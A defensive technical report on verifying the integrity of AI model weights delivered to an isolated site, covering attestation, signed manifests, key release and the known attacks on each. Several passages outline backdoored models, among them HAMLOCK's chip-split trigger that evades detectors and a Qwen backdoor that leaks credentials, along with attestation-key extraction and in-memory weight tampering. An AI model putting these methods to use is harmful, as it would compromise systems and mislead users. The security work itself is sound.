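The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs much less hardware, which suits smaller parts such as drives and controllers. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret *u*. At start-up, the chip combines the secret with the hash of the first program *p* that somebody could have changed, in simplified form

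*c* = *H*(*u* ‖ *H*(*p*))

and then hides *u* until the next restart. The program receives *c* and derives its keys from it. An altered program gets a different *c* and cannot produce the old keys, so it cannot sign as the original device. But a genuine update to *p* also changes the keys, so the manufacturer has to certify new ones. Designers usually keep the first program very small and let it certify the keys of the larger programs that change more often.

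A sealed computer would contain several roots of trust. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft use in their AI systems. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "composite device", in which one part collects the reports from all the others and passes them on together. The recipient needs reference values for every part and evidence that all the reports came from the same box.

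### Who vouches for what?

*RFC 9334* describes attestation in terms of roles, and one person or machine can have several of them.

| Role | What it does | In the invented shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The sealed computer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key and its ability to measure | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected hashes | The sender |
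| Verifier | Compares the report with the expected values | A laptop at the site |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The recipient |

The manufacturer's endorsement, like the certificates that cards present over SPDM, shows only that the chip is genuine, and a look-alike module may also contain a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. They suggest either giving the verifier the key of each permitted device or having the owner endorse its own devices. For one module, it is simpler to give the module's key to the laptop that checks it.

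A developer with hundreds of modules might prefer to endorse them itself. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a tool with which the owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and the verifier checks that the same ID appears in the attestation report. This added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel processors. The tool also supports AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one mainly for cloud companies. Sakurai works for the company that developed the tool and so has an interest in how the tool compares, but anyone can inspect the code.

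The verifier should also be at the recipient's site, even if it is only a laptop. In the "passport" arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a verifier examines the device once and signs the result, which the device then shows to others. If that examination took place at the sender's building on Monday, the passport would not show whether the device was altered on the way to a Thursday delivery.

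### Checking for revoked keys without a network

A genuine certificate can stop being trustworthy if someone steals the key or finds a flaw in the chip. The issuer then adds it to a revocation list, a signed file of the certificates it has withdrawn. A connected verifier can download the latest list, but someone has to bring it to an isolated site.

The sender could put the lists on the same drive as the reference values. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a common format for reference values and endorsements, still a draft in 2026. The laptop checks each list's signature, date and number. The number must not be lower than that of the last list the site accepted, because a lower number may mean that somebody is passing off an old list as current. Sakurai's tool accepts such a file, and checking it took less than a millisecond in tests. The owner can also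 withdraw its own endorsement at once, without waiting for the processor's manufacturer.

A list of compromised keys published on Monday can't include a key stolen on Tuesday. The recipient could phone the sender just before the check to ask whether the module is still in good standing, but this would be impractical for thousands of modules.

A certificate's expiry date limits the damage if nobody calls. Amazon's Snowball, a device for carrying data, used certificates that expired after 360 days (AWS, 2022). Customers originally had to replace the device when its certificate expired, but since April 2022 they have been able to install a new certificate with a software update. For a 72-hour trip, the sender could issue a certificate that lasts ten days. The laptop then needs an accurate clock, because setting the clock back could make an expired certificate look valid.

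### Comparing the parts

Hashes can be correct even when someone has swapped a drive or network card. A platform certificate, which is a signed list of a computer's components, helps to detect such changes. It usually includes each component's maker, model and serial number, and it identifies the computer's TPM so that nobody can use the list for a different machine.

The US standards agency NIST demonstrated this with several manufacturers in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). The manufacturer makes a list of the computer's components at the factory. When the computer arrives, the customer runs a program that compares the installed components with the list, and later repeats the comparison while the computer is in use. After a legitimate repair, somebody has to sign an update to the list, or the next comparison will fail.

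Suppose the sealed computer's inventory lists eight accelerators on both Monday and Thursday, but one serial number on Thursday's list was not on Monday's. Somebody has swapped a card, and counting the cards would not have revealed the swap.

The inventory is weaker evidence than attestation because it relies largely on what the parts report about themselves. A counterfeit drive could report the serial number of the drive it replaced, unless it must also prove its identity with a private key. A small device that only listens to the signals on a wire reports nothing, so it would not appear in any inventory.

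### Weighing and imaging

Weighing is the cheapest way to look for an extra device. If the computer weighs 100 kg and the device weighs 5 g, the difference is 1 part in 20,000, too small for an ordinary freight scale to detect. Even with a good scale, the device would be hard to detect because dust and new labels might add a gram or two. Weighing the cards separately works much better, because 5 g on a 500 g card is 1%. An intruder could also remove something of the same weight, so a correct weight is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

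An ordinary X-ray image shows the shape and position of parts but flattens them into one plane, and a dense copper cooler can hide whatever is behind it. Computed tomography combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one. Scanning a 40 cm square circuit board and the 5 cm of space above it at a resolution of 0.05 mm would produce 64 billion points, or 128 GB at 2 bytes each. A component 1 mm wide would be 20 points across, so a careful comparison should find it. But 0.05 mm is several thousand times the size of the smallest structures in a modern chip, so the scan would not detect a change in a chip's circuits.

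All these methods compare the device with a measurement or image taken before dispatch. They also conflict with tamper response, because opening the enclosure to look inside erases the keys, and X-rays may set off a radiation sensor. The sender can avoid the conflict by imaging the parts before closing the enclosure, then relying on the enclosure.

| What the attacker did | Attestation | Parts inventory | Imaging |
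|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a look-alike without the private key | Detects it | Detects it unless the parts report false numbers | Detects it if the parts look different |
| Altered the start-up software | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Swapped a card for another of the same model | Detects it if the card has its own key | Detects it unless the card reports a false number | Probably misses it |
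| Added a device that only listens | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the image is clear enough |
| Copied the private key | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the attacker left marks |

### How Apple checks its servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI models too large for its phones and laptops. Its threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server. The following account of its checks comes from Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

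1. At the factory, staff record the components of each server and take high-resolution images of them.
2. They then seal the server and activate a tamper switch.
3. When the server arrives at the data centre, several teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. Only then does the server get a certificate for its keys, which derive from a secret inside its security processor.

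A customer's phone refuses to send data to a server without a valid certificate. If the certificate is issued only after the server has arrived and been inspected, a server stolen in transit never gets one, whereas a thief could immediately use a certificate issued at the factory. Issuing the certificate after inspection would also suit a model module very well. An isolated site, however, would need an official to bring the signing equipment, or would have to send out the inspection results and wait for a certificate to come back.

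Apple also plans for compromised servers that pass this procedure. It claims only that its checks make an attack on many servers too expensive and likely to be discovered. To limit smaller attacks, it hides from its own equipment which customer a request comes from, so that nobody can steer a chosen person's data to a compromised server. It also ensures that each server can decrypt only a small share of all requests. These measures depend on having many servers, but a site may have only one model module. All the site's questions would then go to that module, and an attacker who finds the right crate would know whose questions it will receive.

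Apple's announcement gives no figures for how often the imaging finds an added part. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, says the system has since expanded to Google's data centres and Nvidia's accelerators. It also describes attestation that relies on roots of trust from two independent vendors, and a permanent ledger of every hardware component. Using two vendors would be sensible for a module too, since an attacker with one vendor's keys could not forge a whole report.

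### What AWS checks on a Snowball

Snowball is more like a model module, because it is a computer that travels by ordinary courier and can run software offline. Customers use it to move up to 210 TB of data at a time to or from AWS.

The device has a TPM, and AWS inspects every device both visually and cryptographically for signs of tampering. AWS's *Data Protection in Amazon Snowball Edge Edge* explains that this happens when a device arrives at AWS. For a module carrying a model to a customer, the important inspection is at the other end, where the customer has less to work with:

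- AWS's *Using an Amazon Snowball Edge Device* tells customers to look for damage or obvious tampering. If anything looks suspicious, they should not connect the device to their network, and AWS will send a replacement.
- To unlock the device, the customer needs a file and a code that work only with that device and that customer's account. Anyone who has both can read the contents, so they should not travel in the same box.
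- The device contains small radio tags that a customer can scan with an Android app, using a QR code specific to the device. But AWS no longer offers the app for download, so only customers who already have it can do this check.

AWS describes the box as "tamper-resistant" on one of its pages and "tamper-evident" on another, though these are different properties. Its process seems adequate for encrypted backups, for which theft and loss are the main worries. The process gives a customer much less help in telling whether somebody added a component on the way.

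Snowball is also a poor choice for a new project. AWS stopped offering it to new customers on 7 November 2025 and plans to end support in its commercial regions on 31 December 2026. Customers with active jobs in its GovCloud and ADC regions, which mainly serve the US government, are exempt. AWS suggests alternatives such as a building where customers can upload data from their own drives, and Outposts, computers for a customer's site that can run for up to seven days without a connection to AWS. Neither would suit a permanently isolated site.

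### What the attacks of 2025 achieved

Attestation assumes that nobody else has the module's private key. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine can obtain such a key from common server processors with confidential computing.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an attack called WireTap, which its discoverers disclosed on 30 September. They obtained a signing key from an Intel system in less than 45 minutes, using under $1,000 of hardware. With the key, they forged attestation reports that Intel's own verification software accepted. They then used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain network and received a secret meant only for protected machines.

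*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) followed four weeks later with an attack on newer processors. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which had the status "UpToDate", and signing keys from protected software on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. In another test, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running the work with no protection. Composite devices carry this risk because each report can be genuine but come from a different box.

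The times and prices don't account for the researchers' skill and preparation, and neither do Johnston's figures for seals. According to a description in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes, but the attacker needs control of the core of the operating system as well as physical access. An owner attacking their own server already has that control, whereas a driver carrying someone else's sealed computer would first have to get past the enclosure, secure boot and any start-up lock. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt on an AI module.

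Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope, as Nvidia does for physical attacks on its confidential computing. The manufacturers expect the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the servers, which is reasonable in a guarded building, but a van has no such operator to guard its cargo. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The older design for personal computers was stronger but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server design can protect 1 TB.

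Some attacks do not require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts a root secret on which attestation depends.

### What is a valid report worth after a night in a depot?

A valid report shows that the signer had the right key and signed the right hashes. Someone other than the unaltered module could have signed it with a stolen key, so the recipient also needs to know where the module has been and who could have taken the key.

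Bayes' theorem gives an idea of how much this matters. All the figures here are invented, and for simplicity a clean module always passes. On a guarded trip, suppose the chance of tampering is 1 in 1,000, and that a tampered module passes attestation 5% of the time because the attacker has had little chance to get the key. For a module that passes,

P(tampering | pass) = (0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999) ≈ 0.00005

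or 1 in 20,000. Now suppose the module spent a night with a capable attacker, so that the chance of tampering is 1 in 10 and half of the tampered modules would pass. The chance of tampering after a pass is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%. The two reports could be identical in every byte, yet the risk is about a thousand times higher in the second case.

An attacker who steals a module's key can return the module in perfect condition and still forge its reports until the certificate expires or somebody revokes it. Birkholz and colleagues similarly suggest that a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not the same devices when someone else holds them. Sakurai's endorsements also depend on attackers being unable to reach the owner's machines, and they do not cover tampering in the supply chain. The sender should therefore suspend its endorsement of a module at dispatch and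 renew it only after the inspection on arrival.

An identity key would be much harder to steal from a small tamper-responsive card, such as the level 4 devices that banks use, than from the main processor's memory. The card would still depend on the main computer for measurements, as a TPM does, so an attacker who altered the hardware might send the card false ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced groups, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

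In the invented shipment, somebody connected the computer to power for 15 minutes on Wednesday morning, longer than the three minutes quoted for the fastest attack. But an attacker would have had to open the case to reach the processor's memory, and the log contains no alarm from the enclosure. The mesh around the computer is therefore the recipient's best reason to believe the attestation report. If the computer had only had a label across its lid, the same report would deserve far less confidence.

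## How can the recipient tell that the right model is inside?

The recipient of the hypothetical shipment now has fairly good evidence that the sealed computer is the one the sender packed, but its drives could still hold the wrong model. The sender's staff might have loaded last year's version by mistake, or somebody might have changed a few files before the packer closed the case. To rule this out, the sender and recipient first have to agree on what "the model" includes.

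### What counts as the same model?

The weights do most of the work, but several smaller files also affect the answers.

| Part | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into an output | Plant a hidden behaviour |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and settings, such as the longest input it accepts | Make the model ignore the end of long documents |
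| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each a number | Swap two words |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights that specialise the model | Undo its training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Numerical format | Sets how many bits store each weight | Make answers less accurate |
| Safety components | Give the model standing instructions and filter questions and answers | Let through what the sender meant to block |

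Two modules hold the same model only if all six parts match. Suppose the tokenizer maps "safe" to 3141 and "unsafe" to 5926, and someone swaps them. A nurse types "Is this dose safe?", but the model receives the numbers for "Is this dose unsafe?" The dose is too high, so the model correctly answers "Yes, it is unsafe", which the tokenizer turns into "Yes, it is safe". The hash of the weights still matches because the swap changed none of their 10¹² bytes.

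An adapter is easy to overlook because it is small. A common kind leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it has about 67 million weights. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the adapter has 262,144, or about 0.4% as many. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a check has to cover the main model, the adapter and the link between them.

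The numerical format matters too. The terabyte would hold 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits would shrink them to 250 GB and let the model run on cheaper hardware, but its answers would sometimes differ. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting how well it does its tasks. Fine-tuning (further training) and merging models can do the same.

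### A signed manifest, step by step

The sender can cover all these parts with one manifest. The procedure below follows Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group:

1. The sender collects every file that belongs to the model in one folder.
2. A program computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes next to the file names.
3. It puts the list into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
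4. The sender signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. On arrival, the recipient checks that the signing key belongs to the expected sender, and then checks the signature.
6. The recipient's program recomputes the hashes from the files on the drive and compares them with the manifest. The model passes only if every file matches.

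The program should also reject any file that is not on the list, since an extra adapter would leave all the other hashes correct.

One signature over the whole list of files is stronger than a separate signature on each file, because it shows that the sender meant these files to go together. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's safety filter, and both signatures would be genuine.

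The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS works with any type of model file and can include datasets as well as the weights, configuration and tokenizer. OMS stores the manifest in a format called in-toto, which software developers already used. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches items purely by their hashes. That would not be enough for a model, because if somebody swapped the names of two adapters, both hashes would still be in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that pairs each hash with the path to its file, so a program can detect the swap by comparing both.

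Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. HiddenLayer, a security company, reported that Google was working on a prototype. All three companies helped develop OMS, so this is not yet evidence of wide adoption. They also designed it mainly for downloaded models, and nobody appears to have published a trial with a shipped module. But the format doesn't depend on how the files travel, and someone who receives a model on a shipped drive needs a signed list as much as someone who downloads it.

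The weights in the invented shipment are encrypted, so the sender should make two manifests. The first lists the encrypted files, which the module can check on arrival without the key. The second lists the unencrypted files, which the module can check once it has the key. If the team that trained the model makes the second manifest before the packers receive the files, the second check will also show whether the packers encrypted the wrong folder. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could alter it between the end of training and release.

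### How does the recipient get the right key?

An OMS signature file can include the public key or certificate needed to check it. This is convenient, but an attacker who replaced the model could replace the key to match.

The recipient therefore needs to get or confirm the sender's key separately from the shipment. The two sides could exchange keys in person when they sign the contract. Or the recipient could take the key from the box, compute its SHA-256 hash and read it to the sender over the phone. The hash is 64 characters long, so this takes a minute or two. The recipient should call a number it already had, not the one on the packing slip.

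Many developers instead sign with a free service called Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as a company login and records each signature in a public log. Google recommends this as the default because most developers don't want to look after keys. Sigstore suits the invented shipment less well. The sender could watch the log for signatures it never made, but the isolated site cannot look anything up, and outsiders might learn from the log that the sender had just signed a model. A company's own certificates or a bare key pair, which OMS also supports, are better choices here.

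Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can use it to sign anything. The sender could therefore keep the signing key in a hardware security module. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements OMS, describes support for keys held in separate hardware.

### An old model with a valid signature

Suppose the sender has fixed a serious flaw in version 3 of its model and ships version 4. An attacker who kept version 3 and its manifest puts them on the drives instead. The signature is valid because the sender did sign version 3. Engineers call this a rollback attack.

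A version number in the manifest prevents the site from accepting an older version if the site refuses any number lower than the highest it has accepted, as it does with revocation lists. The site must keep its record of that number outside the module, since a new module has no record of earlier deliveries. On a first delivery the site has no record either, so the sender should announce the version by a separate route. It would be better to announce the hash of the manifest, which identifies one exact set of files.

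OMS had no standard field for the version when it came out in June 2025. Maruseac and colleagues listed it among the details they hoped to add, along with training data sources and the hardware used. In the meantime, the sender can put the version number in a small text file and include it in the manifest. The same file could name the module and the recipient, so that nobody can pass off a model that the sender signed for another customer.

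Sometimes a site has a good reason to return to an earlier version, for instance if version 4 is worse than version 3 at the site's main task. The sender can then sign version 3's files again as version 5. This takes little effort, and the site never has to make an exception to the rule.

### Is it enough to check a sample?

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing very large files in portions. In pieces of 4 MB, the terabyte gives

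10¹² / (4 × 10⁶) = 250,000 hashes

At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 8 MB. The sender can arrange them in a Merkle tree, like the entries in the module's log. The tree needs 18 levels of hashing above the pieces, because 17 levels cover only 131,072 pieces and 18 cover 262,144. The recipient can check any piece with 18 hashes.

If an attacker has altered one of the 250,000 pieces, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.4% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the recipient would have to read 95% of the data. Sampling is faster, since reading 1,000 pieces at 5 GB/s takes 0.8 seconds and reading the whole terabyte takes 200 seconds.

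Help Net Security reports that researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input) by changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In the invented shipment, that would be 200 MB. If the changed weights were next to each other, they would fill 50 pieces, and the sample would miss all of them about 82% of the time.

| Altered pieces | Chance that a sample of 1,000 finds at least one |
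|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 98% |
| All 250,000 | 100% |

Sampling can quickly show that the drives hold a completely different model, since nearly every piece would be wrong. But sampling instead of checking every piece gives up most of the protection against a careful attacker, and it saves only three minutes at the end of a 72-hour trip.

### Who computes the hashes, and how fast?

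If the module is a passive drive, the recipient's own servers can hash the weights. A sealed computer that doesn't let the recipient read its weights has to check them itself and report the result, but a counterfeit could copy the expected hash from the manifest into its report. Attestation must therefore cover the hashing program, and the signed attestation report should include the top hash that the module computed.

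Hashing can take longer than reading the drive. Spoczynski and Melara say that a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor, and a model close to 1 TB takes tens of minutes. A standard hash such as SHA-256 goes through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores don't help with a single file unless the sender has split it, for example into 250,000 pieces. If one core takes five minutes for 100 GB, it handles a third of a gigabyte per second, and 15 cores can keep up with a 5 GB/s drive.

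A graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI accelerator, can hash thousands of pieces of a model at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. Each thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU then combines the results in a tree. The design that reads weights already in the GPU's memory was usually the fastest, and it was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a 64-core processor.

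The choice of hash function explains much of that range. The largest gain was for SHA-3. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and the gains for that function ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all of Gan and Ghodsi's designs. Their largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters, or 6.4 GB at 4 bytes each. That is less than 1% of the invented shipment and fits easily in the card's 48 GB of memory. A terabyte would have to be spread over many accelerators or pass through them in portions, so hashing it may not reach the same speeds.

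If a module's drives deliver 5 GB/s, a faster hash wouldn't shorten the 200 seconds. The better reason to use the GPU is that it can check the weights in the same memory where it will use them.

### Why not just test the model?

Asking the model questions and checking its answers can show that it works, but not that it is the right model, because a backdoored model also works until its trigger appears in the input. Suppose the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers, so a million tests that each tried a different one would have a 1 in 125 million chance of finding it.

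Such backdoors are cheap to build. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model published by Alibaba. When the model ran in a coding tool and received the trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and other credentials.

In their joint paper, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking the signature before testing the model, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model comes without a signature, they suggest recording its integrity as an open risk. That seems right for a module as well. A recipient can decide to use an unsigned model, but its origin remains unconfirmed even if it tests well.

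The order also matters because opening a model file can run a program. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which allows this, so a recipient who loads such a model to test it may run an attacker's code before the test begins.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that tests of the model alone cannot set off, because half of it is in the chip. The altered model has at most three changed neurons (units that each compute one value). These neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a small square, but the model still classifies the image correctly. A circuit hidden in the chip detects those values, and a second circuit then changes the result to the one the attacker wants.

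The team tested this on four standard image datasets. With the hidden circuits active, the version with one changed neuron misclassified every image that contained the square, and the version with three did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Without the circuits, at most 0.6% of these images ended up in the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than 3 percentage points.

Two programs that look for backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the altered ones. This is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is hard to detect, because the programs also missed every model with the more conventional backdoor that the team used for comparison. Two other methods, which look for suspicious images by examining what happens inside the model, are a fairer test because they caught 81% to 100% of the trigger images for the conventional backdoor. For HAMLOCK, their highest detection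 rate in the results is 26.6%, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 12.4%. In the 26.6% case, the method also flagged 27.5% of the clean images, so it did no better than guessing.

Testing the complete system didn't help much either. With the hidden circuits active, two methods that use only the inputs and outputs mostly performed close to chance, and both had similar trouble with the conventional backdoor.

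Amgain and colleagues studied only image classifiers on custom chips for small devices and excluded GPUs. They estimated with chip-design software that the circuits add 0.1% or less to the chip's area. They argue that hardware tests would miss something so small, but did not try any. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, team member Swarup Bhunia says he expects the method to work on language models too, and that the team is working on this. He also thinks defenders could succeed by examining finished chips and by monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

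A signed manifest can stop this attack if the chip's maker changes the weights after the sender has signed them, because the hashes no longer match. Once the original weights are restored, the hidden circuits would almost never receive the signal that activates them. But if the changed neurons were already in the model when the sender signed it, every hash would match. Amgain and colleagues describe both routes, one through a model from a public website and the other through a manufacturer that alters a customer's own model.

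### What do tests still add?

A valid signature shows who signed the model, not whether it is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google says its approach assumes nobody has compromised the training systems. Gan and Ghodsi mention a ByteDance intern who sabotaged models at the company. If ByteDance had signed those models afterwards, the signatures would have been valid.

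Tests can also find faults that hashes cannot, such as a broken accelerator or an adapter that is on the drive but didn't load. Before dispatch, the sender could ask the model 200 fixed questions with random sampling turned off, then sign the answers. On arrival, the recipient asks the same questions and compares the answers. A few may differ because of rounding, especially on different hardware, but large differences mean the module isn't running the model correctly.

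A sender can sign test scores as well. Suppose it reports that the model got 82% of 1,000 questions right. If the recipient tests the same model on 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the two scores will usually be within about 3.5 points of each other. A score of 71% would need an explanation. However, a score of 81% would not rule out a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only when its input contains one rare phrase would get the same score as a clean one.

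The recipient should also run tests that the sender didn't choose. A genuine, unaltered model can still do the site's work badly or comply with requests that the site wants it to refuse. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend keeping other safeguards, such as filters and human oversight, in place after installation, partly because these are quicker to update than the weights.

### Between the check and the first answer

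All these hashes describe the files only at the moment of the check. If the module checks the weights on Thursday and loads them from the drive on Friday, somebody could change them overnight. A hostile drive could make the switch itself, supplying the correct data for the check and different data for loading. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking immediately before loading, but two separate reads still leave a gap. It is safer to read the weights once, hash them as they enter memory, and refuse to start the model if the hash is wrong.

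Gan and Ghodsi's software hashes the weights in the GPU's memory. It protects only against changes made before the weights are loaded.

In a demonstration in October 2026, researchers at the security company Eclypsium remotely changed the weights of a model that was already in memory on an Nvidia computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it. The files on the drive, and therefore their hashes, could have been correct throughout.

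The attacker needs network access to the server's management controller or to a data processing unit, a chip that helps run data centres, and certain security settings must be off. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said they depend on how people configure them. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, described the attacks as fundamentally the same as any other direct memory access attack.

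Nvidia's reply is reasonable, but a known attack can still work on a badly configured machine. Some motherboards have also shown their memory protection as active when it was not. The sealed computer should be harder to attack than a normal server because its management controller has no dedicated network port. If the module contains a data processing unit, the sender should remove it or restrict which memory it can access.

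Another attack on weights in memory, GPUHammer, flips bits on certain Nvidia cards. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that it cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% on an RTX A6000, the same type of card Gan and Ghodsi used for hashing. According to the article, the attack is mainly a danger where several customers share a GPU. A module that runs only the sender's software has no other customers, which removes the easiest way to carry out the attack.

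The module could also rehash the weights while running, as Spoczynski and Melara propose. If the software rearranges or converts the weights as it loads them, the sender would have to supply separate hashes. With hourly checks, an altered model would answer questions for half an hour on average before a check detected the change, and an attacker who restored the original weights in time would go undetected. Repeated checks are a useful backup, but blocking access to the memory is more important.

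## When should the decryption key be released, and what if a check fails?

The recipient of the hypothetical shipment has now checked the seals, the log, the computer and the encrypted files, but cannot use the model until the key arrives. Withholding the key is the sender's last way to protect the model's weights if a check fails, because once the key is in the module, the sender can no longer stop a hidden device from reading them.

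### Four ways to deliver a key

The simplest arrangement is to put the key inside the module. The recipient can then switch on the computer and use it without a phone call or a second courier. However, the enclosure has to protect the key for the whole trip, and the sender cannot withhold the key if the module disappears.

The sender can instead send the key separately, with another courier or over the phone. A 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters long. Anyone who overhears the key and has a copy of the drives can decrypt that copy, so for a sealed computer the sender should first encrypt the key with the module's public key. One common method produces 80 bytes, or 160 characters, which is tedious but possible to read aloud.

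Splitting the key between several people protects it against one dishonest or careless holder. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number *s*, the sender picks a random number *a* and gives person number *x* the share

*f(x)* = (*s* + *ax*) mod *p*

where *p* is a prime number and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *s* = 7, *a* = 5 and *p* = 11, the three people get 1, 6 and 0. The first two can subtract their shares to find that *a* is 5. They then take 5 away from the first share, which gives −4, and adding 11 gives 7. One person alone learns nothing, because every possible *s* fits that person's share for some value of *a*.

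Suppose the key is split among three holders, and any two shares can rebuild it. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being out of reach, the key is unavailable 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single holder. A thief with an independent 1% chance of getting each share has only a 0.03% chance of getting at least two. But some computer has to combine the shares, and it then holds the whole key.

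A key broker is a service or person that releases the key only after the module meets stated conditions. The table compares the four arrangements for the sealed computer. The sender has the original weights and can read them at every stage.

| Where the key is | Who else can read the weights in transit | Who else can read them during the checks | Does it work with no outside connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
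| Inside the module | Anyone who gets past the enclosure | The same | Yes |
| Sent separately, unencrypted | Anyone with the key and a copy of the drives | The recipient, if the key has arrived and the drives are readable | Yes, by courier or phone |
| Split between people | Enough holders acting together, with a copy of the drives | The same | Yes, if enough holders can reach the site |
| With a key broker | The broker's administrators, with a copy of the drives | The same | Only with a broker at the site, or a person doing its job by hand |

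After the key is released, the recipient of a passive drive can read and copy everything on it. In a sealed computer, only the module's own software should be able to read the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that this remaining exposure is unavoidable because running a model requires direct access to the values of its weights.

### A broker behind the air gap

NVIDIA publishes a design for running a developer's encrypted model on a customer's own servers. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads its keys and the conditions for releasing them into a key manager on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* names a suitable product from Fortanix, which offers its products as online services or for installation on site. A broker also needs the manufacturers' current certificates and revocation lists. NVIDIA's *Appendix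 F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes a local store for this data, which someone at an isolated site would have to update by hand.

The broker also has to be physically delivered. If it travels with the module, an intruder could reach both in one night at a depot, so it should go by another route, preferably months earlier. The sender must trust the people who run the broker, since NVIDIA does not claim to protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If those people work for the recipient, the broker could require one administrator from each side to approve any change to the release conditions.

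For a single module, the sender can do the broker's job by hand. The sender reads a nonce to the recipient over the phone. The recipient takes the module's signed report out of the site on a disc and emails it to the sender. The sender checks the report, then reads the encrypted key to the recipient.

A power cut erases the decrypted key from the module's memory, so the module needs it again. A broker at the site can release it within minutes, but if the sender has to do it by hand, a power cut on Friday night might keep the model off until Monday. The module could store the key in a tamper-responsive card after the first release, but the key would then stay inside the module permanently and the sender could no longer withhold it.

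### The Weight Custody Manifest, step by step

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys to AI weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview, with a software kit and a public set of 91 tests. OPAQUE had in mind developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The procedure would also suit a sealed computer:

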